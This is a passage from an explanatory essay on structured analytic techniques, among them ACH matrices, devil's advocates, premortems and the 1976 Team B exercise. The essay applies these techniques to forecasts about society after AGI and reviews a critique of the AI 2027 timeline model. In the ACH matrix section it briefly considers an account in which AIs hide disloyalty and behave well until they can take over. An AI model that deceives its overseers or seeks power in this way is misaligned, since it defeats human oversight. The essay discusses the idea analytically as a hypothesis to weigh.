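| Considered which clues were diagnostic | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 60% | 4% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |

The ACH group worked more thoroughly in several ways but was hardly more likely to find the right answer. Its members also tended to ignore the population figures, which the method has no step for using. The fifth row counts against the idea that a matrix exposes reasoning, since more than a third of the ACH group reached a conclusion that didn't follow from their own matrix. The other group's 100% in that row is less reliable, because Dhami and colleagues could check only 16 of its 25 members.

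A defender of ACH could object that most of the trained analysts didn't really use it. Only five of the 25 followed Heuer's rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. In the other group, 14 people drew a matrix like Heuer's without any training. The experiment therefore compared methods that were often similar, and with groups of 25 it could have missed a moderate benefit. The result is still relevant to an agency deciding whether to pay for the training, because the experiment tested ACH as trained analysts actually practise it.

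The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. The four numbers should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. The ACH group's probabilities differed from the answers given by Bayes' rule by an average of 26 percentage points, and the other group's by 21. The ACH group did worse on both measures, but neither difference between the groups was statistically significant.

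The one clear benefit of ACH was that it helped analysts judge how useful each clue was. The ACH group's ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. Going through the clues one at a time seems to have taught people which ones mattered. But within the ACH group, those who rated the clues best were not noticeably more accurate about the tribes, so analysts were going wrong somewhere between judging the evidence and combining it.

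Real intelligence reports seldom give exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel used vaguer terms. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to decide in six cases whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Each case included a background check that made one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants with ratings such as "fairly reliable". The participants had first said what probability they attached to each phrase, so the researchers could compare each person's conclusions with what followed from that person's own interpretations.

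People who used ACH were no more consistent than those who used no technique. The six cases included pairs that differed only in which way the evidence pointed. Answers to matching cases differed by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 points without it, a borderline statistically significant gap. Both groups were also far too cautious. Their own readings of the evidence implied probabilities that were, on average, about 33 points away from 50%, but their answers, once adjusted to add up to 100%, were only 13 points away.

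ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. When there are only two possibilities, an informant who is right half the time provides no information, but reports that participants thought had a 50% chance of being right still had about a third of the effect of reports they considered certain. The study can't show whether ACH made people less accurate, because the cases had no correct answers. The participants were not analysts, and their only introduction to ACH was one slide and instructions during the task.

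In a study published in 2024, researchers tested the layout of the matrix separately. They gave 161 staff and students at a British university a problem in which counting only supporting evidence led to the wrong hypothesis. Most people who saw the evidence in Heuer's layout, or as plain text, chose the wrong hypothesis. Most of those who saw the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns did not, perhaps because they could read everything about one hypothesis in a single row.

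The same researchers gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. Only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone, the habit ACH is meant to correct, while 66% weighed evidence on both sides. Another 15%, about nine people, counted only the evidence against each hypothesis, as Heuer recommends. Only a third of them changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, compared with 98% of those who weighed both sides. The group was small and the study didn't test the full ACH procedure, but the results suggest that Heuer's rule may replace a better habit that many analysts already have.

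### Correcting the answers afterwards

The experiment with the four tribes also tested two ways to improve analysts' probabilities without changing how they think. The first, recalibration, replaces a set of probabilities that doesn't add up to 100% with the nearest set that does. For example, if an analyst gave the tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which total 120%, recalibration would change them to 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. The second, aggregation, meant averaging several analysts' answers.

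Recalibration reduced the average error of all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15. Averaging their recalibrated answers reduced it to 9 points, and averaging the answers of only two or three analysts achieved most of that improvement. Giving more weight to analysts whose original answers came closer to adding up correctly did not help.

These gains look more impressive than they are because guesses that ignore the clues can score well on this problem. Giving each tribe 25% would have produced an average error of 13.5 points, which is better than the typical analyst even after recalibration. Repeating the tribes' shares of the population would have produced an error of 9.5 points, about as good as all 50 analysts combined, though it would have picked the wrong tribe. Recalibration even reduced the error of random numbers from 33 points to 21. Averaging did bring out some real knowledge, because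 larger groups of analysts ranked the tribes more accurately, while larger groups of random answers did not.

These corrections could help an agency that needs one estimate, but they are less useful in a dispute between camps. In the 2023 collaboration on AI risk, the two groups' final medians averaged about 10%, a number that perhaps few people on either side would have defended.

### Why reviewers disagree about ACH

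Coulthart's dissertation is much more favourable to ACH than these experiments are. Its systematic review, based on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, found moderate to strong evidence for three of 12 techniques, including ACH. A later critical review covered six experiments that tested ACH directly. It concluded that the method as a whole has little or no benefit and may do harm, and advised agencies to stop requiring it.

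Timing explains part of the difference. Coulthart wrote before the experiments with the tribes and the graffiti suspects, when the direct evidence was thinner and more mixed. Artner and colleagues mention a study from 2000 in which structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, ACH reduced confirmation bias in participants with no experience of analysis, but not in experienced ones. Dhami and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the experienced participants showed less bias to begin with.

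The reviewers also seem to have asked different questions. Evidence that people reason better when they weigh evidence carefully supports part of ACH, but it doesn't show that all eight steps together produce more accurate answers. The two sides disagree less about the fifth step, ACH's most distinctive, than their verdicts suggest. Coulthart found that weighting evidence appears to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and an experiment with 21 graduate students also pointed that way. Both findings support changing the fifth step.

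The critics' evidence is not fully independent, since David Mandel helped run several of the main experiments and co-wrote the critical review. But other researchers have found much the same. Karvetski and Mandel cite a 2019 study by Whitesmith in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. In an experiment with 191 law students, those trained in ACH judged a suspect's guilt much as the others did, and only about a third of them reported using the matrix.

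A looser procedure may work better. The TRACE project developed software that lets people use reasoning aids in any order they choose. Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2018) reported from the project that a light structure was more effective than a rigid one. In a later experiment, TRACE users produced better reasoning than people who followed a technique with a fixed order of steps and people who worked unaided.

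This result is stronger evidence for flexibility than against ACH. The ordered technique had no matrix and, unlike ACH, let supporting evidence affect the ranking of hypotheses. The participants were graduates recruited online, and the researchers judged the quality of their written reasoning, as Heuer would have wanted. A well-argued report can still reach the wrong conclusion, so the result doesn't show that TRACE would have done better on the problem of the four tribes.

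### Three accounts of society after AGI

The matrix can also compare rival accounts of the future. In the first, which resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's, people stay in charge. In the second, the example claim is true and the owners of obedient AI hold most of the power. In the third, AIs with goals of their own take over, as in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*. The entries below are illustrative judgements.

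| Evidence today | People stay in charge | Owners rule | AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI far outdoes people at some mental tasks | Fits, if its use spreads slowly | Fits | Fits |
| Most workers still have jobs | Fits | Fits, because AI isn't yet cheaper at almost everything | Fits, because AI still needs people |
| Voters still remove governments | Fits | Fits, because the loss comes later | Fits, because the takeover comes later |
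| Nobody can guarantee that an AI has the goals its makers intended | Fits, if outside controls work | Fits, if someone solves the problem in time | Fits |
| AI usually does what people ask | Fits | Fits | Fits, because a disloyal AI might hide it |
| Norway's state has large oil revenues, and voters still remove its governments | Fits | Weakly against | Irrelevant |

Heuer's fourth step would remove the first five rows, because they fit all three accounts. Those rows may fit some accounts slightly better than others, but using the differences requires estimating probabilities instead of writing "fits". The accounts mostly disagree about what happens after AI can do nearly all paid work, so observations from before then are weak evidence about which account is right.

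Norway is then the only evidence left, so the example claim ranks last in the count because of one country. Yet Mara's own calculation gave evidence from oil states very little weight.

Heuer's rule also favours accounts that nothing can contradict. The account in which AI rules has no marks against it, partly because it allows for AIs that behave well until they are ready to take over. Heuer's advice about deception is a good reason to keep such a hypothesis on the list, but a lack of marks against it shouldn't count as evidence for it. An account compatible with many outcomes must assign each a lower probability, so under Bayes' rule a more specific account becomes more probable relative to it when its predictions come true.

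The three accounts don't cover every possibility. AGI might never arrive, or a treaty like the one in Plan A might change what follows. Two of the accounts could also be true at different times, if owners ruled for twenty years and then lost control to their machines. An analyst would therefore have to give each account a date before asking which is most likely.

The method's eighth step, listing future events to watch for, looks more useful for scenarios about society after AGI than counting the evidence against each hypothesis. The Forecasting Research Institute's "value of information" measure quantifies a similar idea.

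Mara and Tom might also learn something by filling in the matrix separately and comparing their entries. If they disagree only about Norway, they know to discuss how much its government needs its citizens. Heuer thought ACH would help colleagues find where they disagree this way, but Dhami and colleagues found little evidence that it does. In the one study they discuss, nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. All of them still showed confirmation bias, and it was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. Every group used ACH, so the study can't show whether the matrix helped.

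## Devil's advocates, rival teams and premortems

If groups whose members already agree are the most biased, an organiser can make sure somebody objects. Companies and intelligence agencies do this in four main ways.

Suppose a think tank has drafted a scenario built on the example claim about citizens losing their influence. One member could act as devil's advocate and argue against the draft, whatever that person believes, without having to offer an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, someone reverses the draft's main assumptions and builds a complete rival scenario from the reversed versions, perhaps one in which voters secure a share of the machines while governments still need the voters' work. The group then debates both scenarios. Competing teams receive the same evidence and write separate accounts, so neither starts from the other's draft. In a premortem, which needs no opponent,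 the leader announces that it is 2045 and the scenario has turned out badly wrong, and everyone writes down why.

The devil's advocate is by far the oldest of the four. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tells its history in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). From 1587 the Catholic Church had an official argue against each candidate for sainthood, and it dropped the traditional post in 1983. When it considered Mother Teresa, it heard instead from the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who sincerely believed she was a fraud and had said so.

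### An assigned critic or none

David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan ran one of the best-known comparisons in 1986. Groups of MBA students worked on a business case using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus. The consensus groups talked until every member could accept the result. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations and better underlying assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry led to the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were happier with one another and more willing to accept their group's decision.

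Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with middle managers. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again did better than consensus, but this time did not differ from each other. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, offer an explanation. Groups that used either method produced better work than their average member, but consensus groups did not, so they may have been wasting some of what their members knew.

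"Better" in these experiments means that judges preferred a written answer to a business case. No company carried out the recommendations, so nobody knows which would have worked.

The results are also less consistent when researchers change the task. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. The advantage of dialectical inquiry was less clear. But in *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), which used a business game with students and experienced managers, dialectical inquiry left players better placed for the long term than either alternative, and they liked it more. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* reviews 52 studies from the fifty years after dialectical inquiry was introduced. It finds that experiments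 favour devil's advocacy, while case studies in organisations support dialectical inquiry. The case studies are weaker evidence, since a company that builds a full rival plan may be well run in other ways. But an hour in a laboratory may be too short to develop a good rival plan.

A few experiments use a problem with a right answer. In a "hidden profile", each member of a group has different clues, and the group can identify the best option only by combining them. *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions on such a problem than groups that talked freely. The groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal conflict, which could make a good decision harder to carry out.

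### An assigned critic or a sincere one

Nemeth doubted that someone playing devil's advocate could replace someone who really disagreed. In her first experiment to test this, four people sat at a table divided by partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. Each had to choose one of eight bands of compensation, from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". The participants all favoured less than $150,000. The messages each participant received from the other three were programmed. Two of the others always seemed to agree with the participant. The third either seemed to agree too or argued for a high award, using the same words whether presented as a sincere dissenter or as a devil's advocate appointed by the experimenter.

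Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter had more ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for their original view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate would do better. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then proposed as many solutions as they could. Participants with a devil's advocate either didn't know what she believed, knew that she disagreed with what she was saying, or knew that she agreed with it. What they knew about her beliefs made no difference. Participants came up with more solutions, and scored higher on a measure combining number and quality, only when the dissenter had not been asked to play a role.

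The third version is the most informative, because the devil's advocate and the sincere dissenter held the same view, gave the same arguments and differed only in whether someone had assigned the role. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to an actor because they can't hope to change an actor's mind. The "sincere" dissenter was in fact an accomplice of the experimenters, typing from a script, so the participants' belief in her sincerity produced the benefit. An organiser who introduces a real doubter as a devil's advocate may therefore lose most of that benefit.

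Neither experiment asked a question with a correct answer. There is no true figure for pain and suffering, and a person can consider both sides carefully and still choose the worse one. The strongest evidence in favour of real disagreement therefore comes from another group of researchers.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates, one of whom was clearly the best once the group had pooled its information. The groups differed in which candidates their members preferred before they met.

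| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All three prefer the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagree, but all are wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagree, and one is right | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone has all the information | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when every member started out wrong, though that comparison only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044). Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and brought up 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. Groups with three different favourites did no better than groups split two against one. Having a member who was already right made more difference than disagreement alone.

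*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) compares real disagreement with devil's advocacy among 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Real disagreement reduced confirmation bias in the groups' search for information more than a devil's advocate did, partly by making members less confident.

These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, since a devil's advocate can be better than no opponent but worse than a real one. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, the dissertation that was favourable to ACH, also found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy and concluded that conflict tends to improve analysis.

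Outside the laboratory, sincere dissent has a much worse record. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller, 2018) combined data from 78 articles on firms whose top managers disagreed about strategy. Disagreement was associated with worse relationships, poorer exchange of information and worse results for the firm. Poor results may cause some of the disagreement, because managers of a failing company have more to argue about. But top managers also have to work together for years after an argument, and their budgets and careers may depend on who wins it, unlike strangers in a laboratory choosing an imaginary job candidate. De Dreu and Weingart likewise warn that the benefits of disagreement quickly disappear when conflict becomes intense. This is a reason to find a scenario's opponents outside the team that wrote it.

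### More reasons, less confidence

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem. Participants assume that their plan has failed, which makes it safe to mention problems they would normally keep quiet about because of politeness or office politics. In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had hardly spoken until then pointed out that the software would not run efficiently on the laptops people used in the field. It turned out that the developers already had a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention.

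In a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who treated it as a possibility. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein cites the experiment in support of premortems in *Performing a Project Premortem*, but misreports it as showing that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins points out the error in *The premortem*.

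Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. They had 178 university students evaluate a plan for responding to an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five procedures. The students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons or only cons. They also regained the most confidence after proposing improvements.

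Whether lower confidence is an improvement depends on how likely the plan was to succeed. Suppose that plans of a certain kind succeed 70% of the time. Someone who is 90% confident in each of them will have an average Brier score of 0.25, and a premortem that lowers their confidence to 70% improves the score to 0.21. If a premortem lowers a colleague's confidence from 70% to 50%, the colleague's score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25. The students' plan had an unknown chance of success, so the experiment can't show whether their lower confidence was more accurate.

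More recent studies have found the same drop in confidence but have not resolved this problem. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students a university's plan for dealing with a security breach. Doing a premortem lowered confidence compared with an unrelated task, but imagining that the plan had succeeded did not. In a second experiment, 43 students lost about as much confidence working alone as in groups, although a study this small could easily have missed a modest difference.

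*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems lowered people's confidence and led them to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. People who did a premortem were no more likely than others to take action to improve their results. Participants were judging their own individual performance, and a team might be less forgiving of such excuses. Still, scenario writers could respond in the same way, by blaming a scenario's failure on a war or a pandemic instead of a mistake in their reasoning.

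One experiment compared the objections with what had happened on a real project. As Collins describes it, Gallop and Bischoff (2016) divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo. The teams' approaches were split evenly between ordinary brainstorming and premortems. Senior academics rated the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible, made better changes to the plan, and more often identified the serious problems that people on the real project had missed. This is much better evidence than a drop in confidence, but it comes from a single project whose outcome was already known.

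### Team B

The experiments on sincere dissent lasted hours and used strangers. In 1976 the CIA ran an exercise much closer to critiquing a long-range scenario, with real experts, real opponents and years of secret evidence.

Each year American intelligence agencies produced a joint estimate of the Soviet Union's nuclear forces and how it intended to use them. Critics, led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, said the agencies had repeatedly predicted too few Soviet missiles. A board of outside advisers to the president wanted other experts to write a competing estimate. The CIA's director, William Colby, resisted the idea in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, approved it. Three outside teams received the same evidence as the agencies' own analysts. One team studied Soviet air defences, another studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third studied Soviet strategic objectives.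 The name "Team B" usually refers to the third team.

Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led that team. Its members and advisers included Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, and Paul Wolfowitz, later deputy secretary of defence. The team's report states that the organisers had picked people who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Nobody set up a team of experts who thought the official estimate was too alarming.

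Team B concluded that Soviet leaders wanted superiority over the United States, not parity, and were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war if one came. It accused the agencies of counting weapons while neglecting what Soviet leaders wrote and said, and of assuming that Soviet planners thought like American ones, a mistake analysts call mirror imaging.

When the two sides met that November, the agencies' analysts, many of them young, were outmatched by their famous opponents. One analyst later compared the meeting to a high-school football team playing the Washington Redskins. The official estimate for 1976 was grimmer than its predecessors, though participants disagree about how much of the change was due to Team B.

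Later evidence undercut Team B's more specific claims. The team expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was about 235. In 1983 the CIA concluded that the growth of Soviet military spending had slowed sharply from about 1976, the year Team B was writing. A CIA review in 1989 found that the agencies' own estimates had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces in every year since 1974, including those that Team B had considered complacent.

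Some of the team's reasoning was also poor. The team found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new way of finding American submarines without listening for them, and suggested that the lack of evidence might mean such a system was already in service undetected. Heuer's advice to keep deception in mind doesn't justify that inference.

Pipes defended the exercise for decades, and parts of his defence are strong. The team's main subject was what Soviet leaders wanted, and getting the number of bombers wrong does not show that it was wrong about that. The agencies really had underestimated Soviet missile numbers in the 1960s. Mirror imaging is a real mistake, and American agencies now teach their analysts to avoid it. Eastern European documents that emerged after the Cold War show that Soviet-bloc armies had planned to use nuclear weapons early and on a large scale in a European war. Pipes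 also considered the one-sided selection a strength, because the purpose was to hear the best case against the official view.

However, war plans are better evidence of how generals meant to fight than of whether their leaders wanted war, and former Soviet officials interviewed in the 1990s described their leaders as afraid of nuclear war. The argument about selection works only if readers treat the result as one side's case. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 1978 that the exercise had been less useful than it could have been because the team represented a single point of view. The team's conclusions had also leaked to the press within weeks, and opponents of arms control used them to support their case.

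Team B had much of what made dissent useful in the experiments: its members were sincere, had all the evidence, and wrote a full rival account. But they were all likely to err in the same direction. One case can't show that competing teams usually mislead, but it shows that sincerity and expertise don't prevent them from misleading. The prediction about bombers included a number and a date, so people can still check it.

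### What RAND could and couldn't learn

Analysts still use the format. Artner and colleagues reviewed 63 intelligence papers for RAND in 2016 and found 18 that used or mentioned a structured technique. One was a "Team A/Team B" paper on a foreign country's political future. The reviewers liked that it developed two explanations fully instead of settling on a bland compromise. But the paper didn't say whether the analysts disagreed or had been assigned sides to argue, and it didn't list events that would show which team was right.

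The review's main finding was that papers using a technique considered a broader range of outcomes. This is not very surprising, because more than half of those papers used alternative scenarios, and a paper made up of several scenarios almost always covers several outcomes. Artner and colleagues did not check whether any of the papers were accurate, and they present the project as a trial run for a larger study. They suggest that the larger study could look at questions whose answers later became known, such as the properties of a secret weapon that was eventually used in battle. Team B's claims about bombers could also be tested this way.

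### Choosing critics for a scenario

The think tank with the draft about citizens' influence should first look for people who already think the draft is wrong. Tom, who doubts the example claim, is a better critic than a colleague assigned to imitate him, and the think tank should introduce him as someone who disagrees. Introducing him that way also matters for written criticism if readers discount an objection once they learn that someone was told to make it, but nobody seems to have tested whether they do.

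One sincere critic is not enough, because Tom may also be wrong. In the experiment with job candidates, groups did best when a member already had the right answer. No one can identify that person in a dispute about 2045, but an organiser can improve the odds of including them by choosing critics who disagree with the draft in different ways. Tom thinks voters will keep their influence. A second critic might think that AI will not obey its owners for long, and a third that it will remain too expensive for most jobs. Choosing three people like Tom would repeat the mistake of 1976.

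Objections take little work to write and suit a particular weak step in a draft, such as the assumption that governments listen to people because they need their labour. A rival account of similar detail takes far more work, but it gives readers a fair comparison, which objections alone do not. The laboratory evidence that a rival account beats a devil's advocate is mixed. Writing one is probably worth the effort for the few assumptions on which the whole story depends, because the 1986 experiment found that its advantage was in dealing with assumptions.

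A scenario's writers can do a premortem before anyone else sees the draft. They should ask which of their own assumptions failed, since people otherwise tend to blame bad luck. Nemeth recommends something more demanding in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. She describes an investment firm whose staff, after choosing a stock to buy, spend several days writing the case against it and then answer questions about that case. She considers this close to real dissent, though her evidence is the firm's example and not an experiment. For a think tank that can't find a real dissenter, several days of writing would still take less work than a second scenario.

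## Commissioned and invited criticism of written scenarios

Red-team review of a scenario is criticism by people invited or paid to find its faults. Unlike a devil's advocate, these reviewers can stick to objections they believe. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A*, has sought out people who disagreed with it. It has invited comments on drafts, asked a forecasting group for its own estimates, offered money to people who find errors, and hired a consultant to criticise its work.

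### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project also wants people to attack their own policies before anyone else does, and *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a procedure for this. They try to write a plausible story in which their proposal makes the world better. At each step they ask what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that no government, company or other actor could do better for itself by acting differently, given what the others are doing. Real actors sometimes fail to serve their own interests, through ignorance or because they can't coordinate, but a writer who includes such a failure has to explain it.

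The procedure is meant to expose six kinds of fault:

| Fault | Example | What goes wrong in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Empty appeal to values | Many nations should develop AGI together, democratically | The proposer can't say who would decide what |
| Bad analogy | Retrain people who lose their jobs, as after earlier waves of automation | AI can do the new jobs too |
| Unexamined goal | Beat China to AGI | The winner has perhaps a year's lead and no idea what to do with it |
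| Actors who ignore their incentives | Countries sign an agreement on AI safety | Each of them looks for a way out of it |
| Inconsistency | The US and China pause before AI outdoes human programmers | The technology for checking the pause doesn't exist yet |
| Missing the main problem | Make AI companies liable for the harm they cause | A company with a rival two months behind loses control of its AI before any court can act |

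The inconsistency came from the project's drafts of Plan A. The writers noticed it while writing and added a crash programme for verification technology earlier in the story. The other five examples are deliberately simple illustrations of problems the procedure could reveal, rather than actual findings.

A supporter of a liability law could reply that it addresses a different danger, such as criminals misusing AI, or that it solves only part of the problem. The AI Futures Project accepts both replies, but then asks how likely the other scenario is and how far the supporter had to depart from their main expectations to make the law matter. It also accepts that a good story isn't enough to justify a policy, just as a construction firm needs a blueprint to win a contract but won't win it on the blueprint alone.

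The project acknowledges four drawbacks of writing scenarios as stories. Readers can't tell confident predictions from incidental details, because it would be awkward to write that the government nationalises AGI "with 38% probability". A story takes longer to read than a list of principles. Writers may become more confident while remaining confused about the parts they skipped. They may also fixate on one future and neglect policies that would work in many. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote both scenarios, argues in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that details are valuable even though they make a story less likely, because they give people specific hypotheses to discuss.

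One reader of the proposal objected that it's a mistake to assume countries follow their interests, because leaders such as Donald Trump often act on ego or whim. A writer could answer by treating the president as the actor instead of the country, but would then have to decide what the president wants. With enough freedom to choose people's motives, a writer can make almost any story look like an equilibrium.

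Suppose the think tank that drafted a scenario about the example claim now proposes a remedy, which is to give every adult equal shares in the companies that own the AI and forbid selling them. At first, people live well on the dividends without jobs. Ten years later, the government needs neither their work nor their taxes, and a finance minister who is short of money wants to cut the dividend. Voters object, but according to the example claim their objections have little effect by then, so the remedy depends on influence that people have already lost. The think tank might respond by also giving shareholders votes on how the machines are used, and by doing this early, while the government still needs workers.

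### Different numbers in the same model

*AI 2027* came with a quantitative forecast of when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Before publication, five forecasters from FutureSearch studied and adapted the forecast's models. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) lists research bottlenecks, AI companies' commercial priorities and government intervention as their reasons for expecting slower progress. Their median date for a superhuman coder was 2032. With Lifland's settings, one version of the model gave August 2027 and another gave December 2028.

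The *AI 2027* supplement puts the forecasts side by side at the top, so readers can see that different reasonable settings lead to dates several years apart. But the team had mainly wanted FutureSearch's estimates of the inputs, and had not specifically asked whether the equations were sound. Hundreds of people reviewed *AI 2027* in some form, but according to one of its authors, almost none of those who received the timeline write-up seem to have looked at it, and none raised the objections that an outsider published two months after the launch.

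### The critique of the timeline model

The outsider was a computational physicist who blogs as titotal. In June 2025 he published a long critique of the model's equations and code, which he had written in his spare time. Before publishing, he asked Lifland to check it for factual errors. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised him for this, for sharing his own code, and for warning readers that he might have made mistakes.

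The simpler version of the model starts from measurements by METR, which tests AI systems. An AI's 80% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time. In early 2025 the longest was about 15 minutes. The forecasters guessed how long a superhuman coder's horizon would have to be, then calculated when AI would reach it. Lifland guessed ten years, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic guessed six weeks.

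Growth is exponential if the horizon doubles at regular intervals, such as every 4.5 months. The authors gave a 45% chance to a faster pattern, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6). The time needed for n doublings is then

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) months.

As n increases, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, however short it was to begin with. The table below shows the calculation for a ten-year horizon, counting a working year as 2,000 hours and leaving out any help that AI gives to AI research.

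| Horizon at the start | Months needed if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Months needed if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 | 45 |

The AI in the second row starts 60 billion times further back but arrives only eight months later under the accelerating pattern. A Reddit user tried the same change in the full simulation. The most likely arrival date was still in 2026, but the median moved to 2035, presumably because the simulation also includes slower growth patterns.

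The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, argues that an AI with a much shorter horizon would be at an earlier point on the curve, where doublings take longer, so anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the first doubling time. This is a good answer to the thought experiment, but it doesn't justify the 10%, which the original model treated as exactly known. At 5%, the limit would be 90 months instead of 45.

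Their case for accelerating growth is mainly theoretical. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, so if anyone builds one, the curve has to turn vertical at some point. They also think that long tasks rely on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can manage a one-year project may need little more to manage a two-year one. By December they believed they should have given accelerating growth a probability above 45%.

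The curve might turn vertical only after a long period of ordinary growth, which the authors acknowledge but think less likely. titotal doubted that longer tasks get easier for AI in the way they describe, because AI has far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from than of short ones. He also drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data, with the superhuman coder arriving anywhere from within a year to never. The authors liked this part and said it would have suited their own blog.

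Another of his objections exposed a bug. The model assumes that AI speeds up AI research by a factor of about 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once there is a superhuman coder. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of the two factors, √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.1. Lifland had meant to average only the extra speed, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.9. titotal found the problem when he ran the model backwards and got factors below 1 for earlier years, which would mean AI had slowed research down. Fixing the bug made the median date nine months later.

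The more complex version of the model, which the authors preferred, used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves, partly on the basis of a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The model had appeared to start from the curve itself. In the critique, titotal at first wrote that the authors had left these dates out of their write-up, but withdrew the accusation after they pointed to the table that contained them. The authors agreed that their explanation was unclear, and dropped RE-Bench from their next model.

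The most public mistake was a graph on the *AI 2027* website, in which a curve rose through METR's measurements towards a superhuman coder in March 2027. Readers could easily mistake the curve for the model's output. The authors had drawn it separately as a simplified illustration, which assumed that each doubling was 15% easier than the last instead of 10%. One data point was twice as high as it should have been, and the two earliest were missing. Kokotajlo and Alexander had both pointed out that new AI systems landed near the curve, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to judge.

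The AI Futures Project apologised for the graph and reported another bug, which meant that the curve had not followed even the 15% rule. It argues that the error understated its case, because the model's typical path was lower in 2025 and the new systems were further ahead of it. That is a reasonable point about speed, but agreement with a curve that the model didn't produce is not evidence for the model's particular pattern of acceleration.

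The authors paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each. Fixing the problems they accepted from the two critics, plus a few small ones they had found themselves, moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's settings. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo had at first replied that the critique would not significantly change their overall median, but they later edited the reply to concede that it might.

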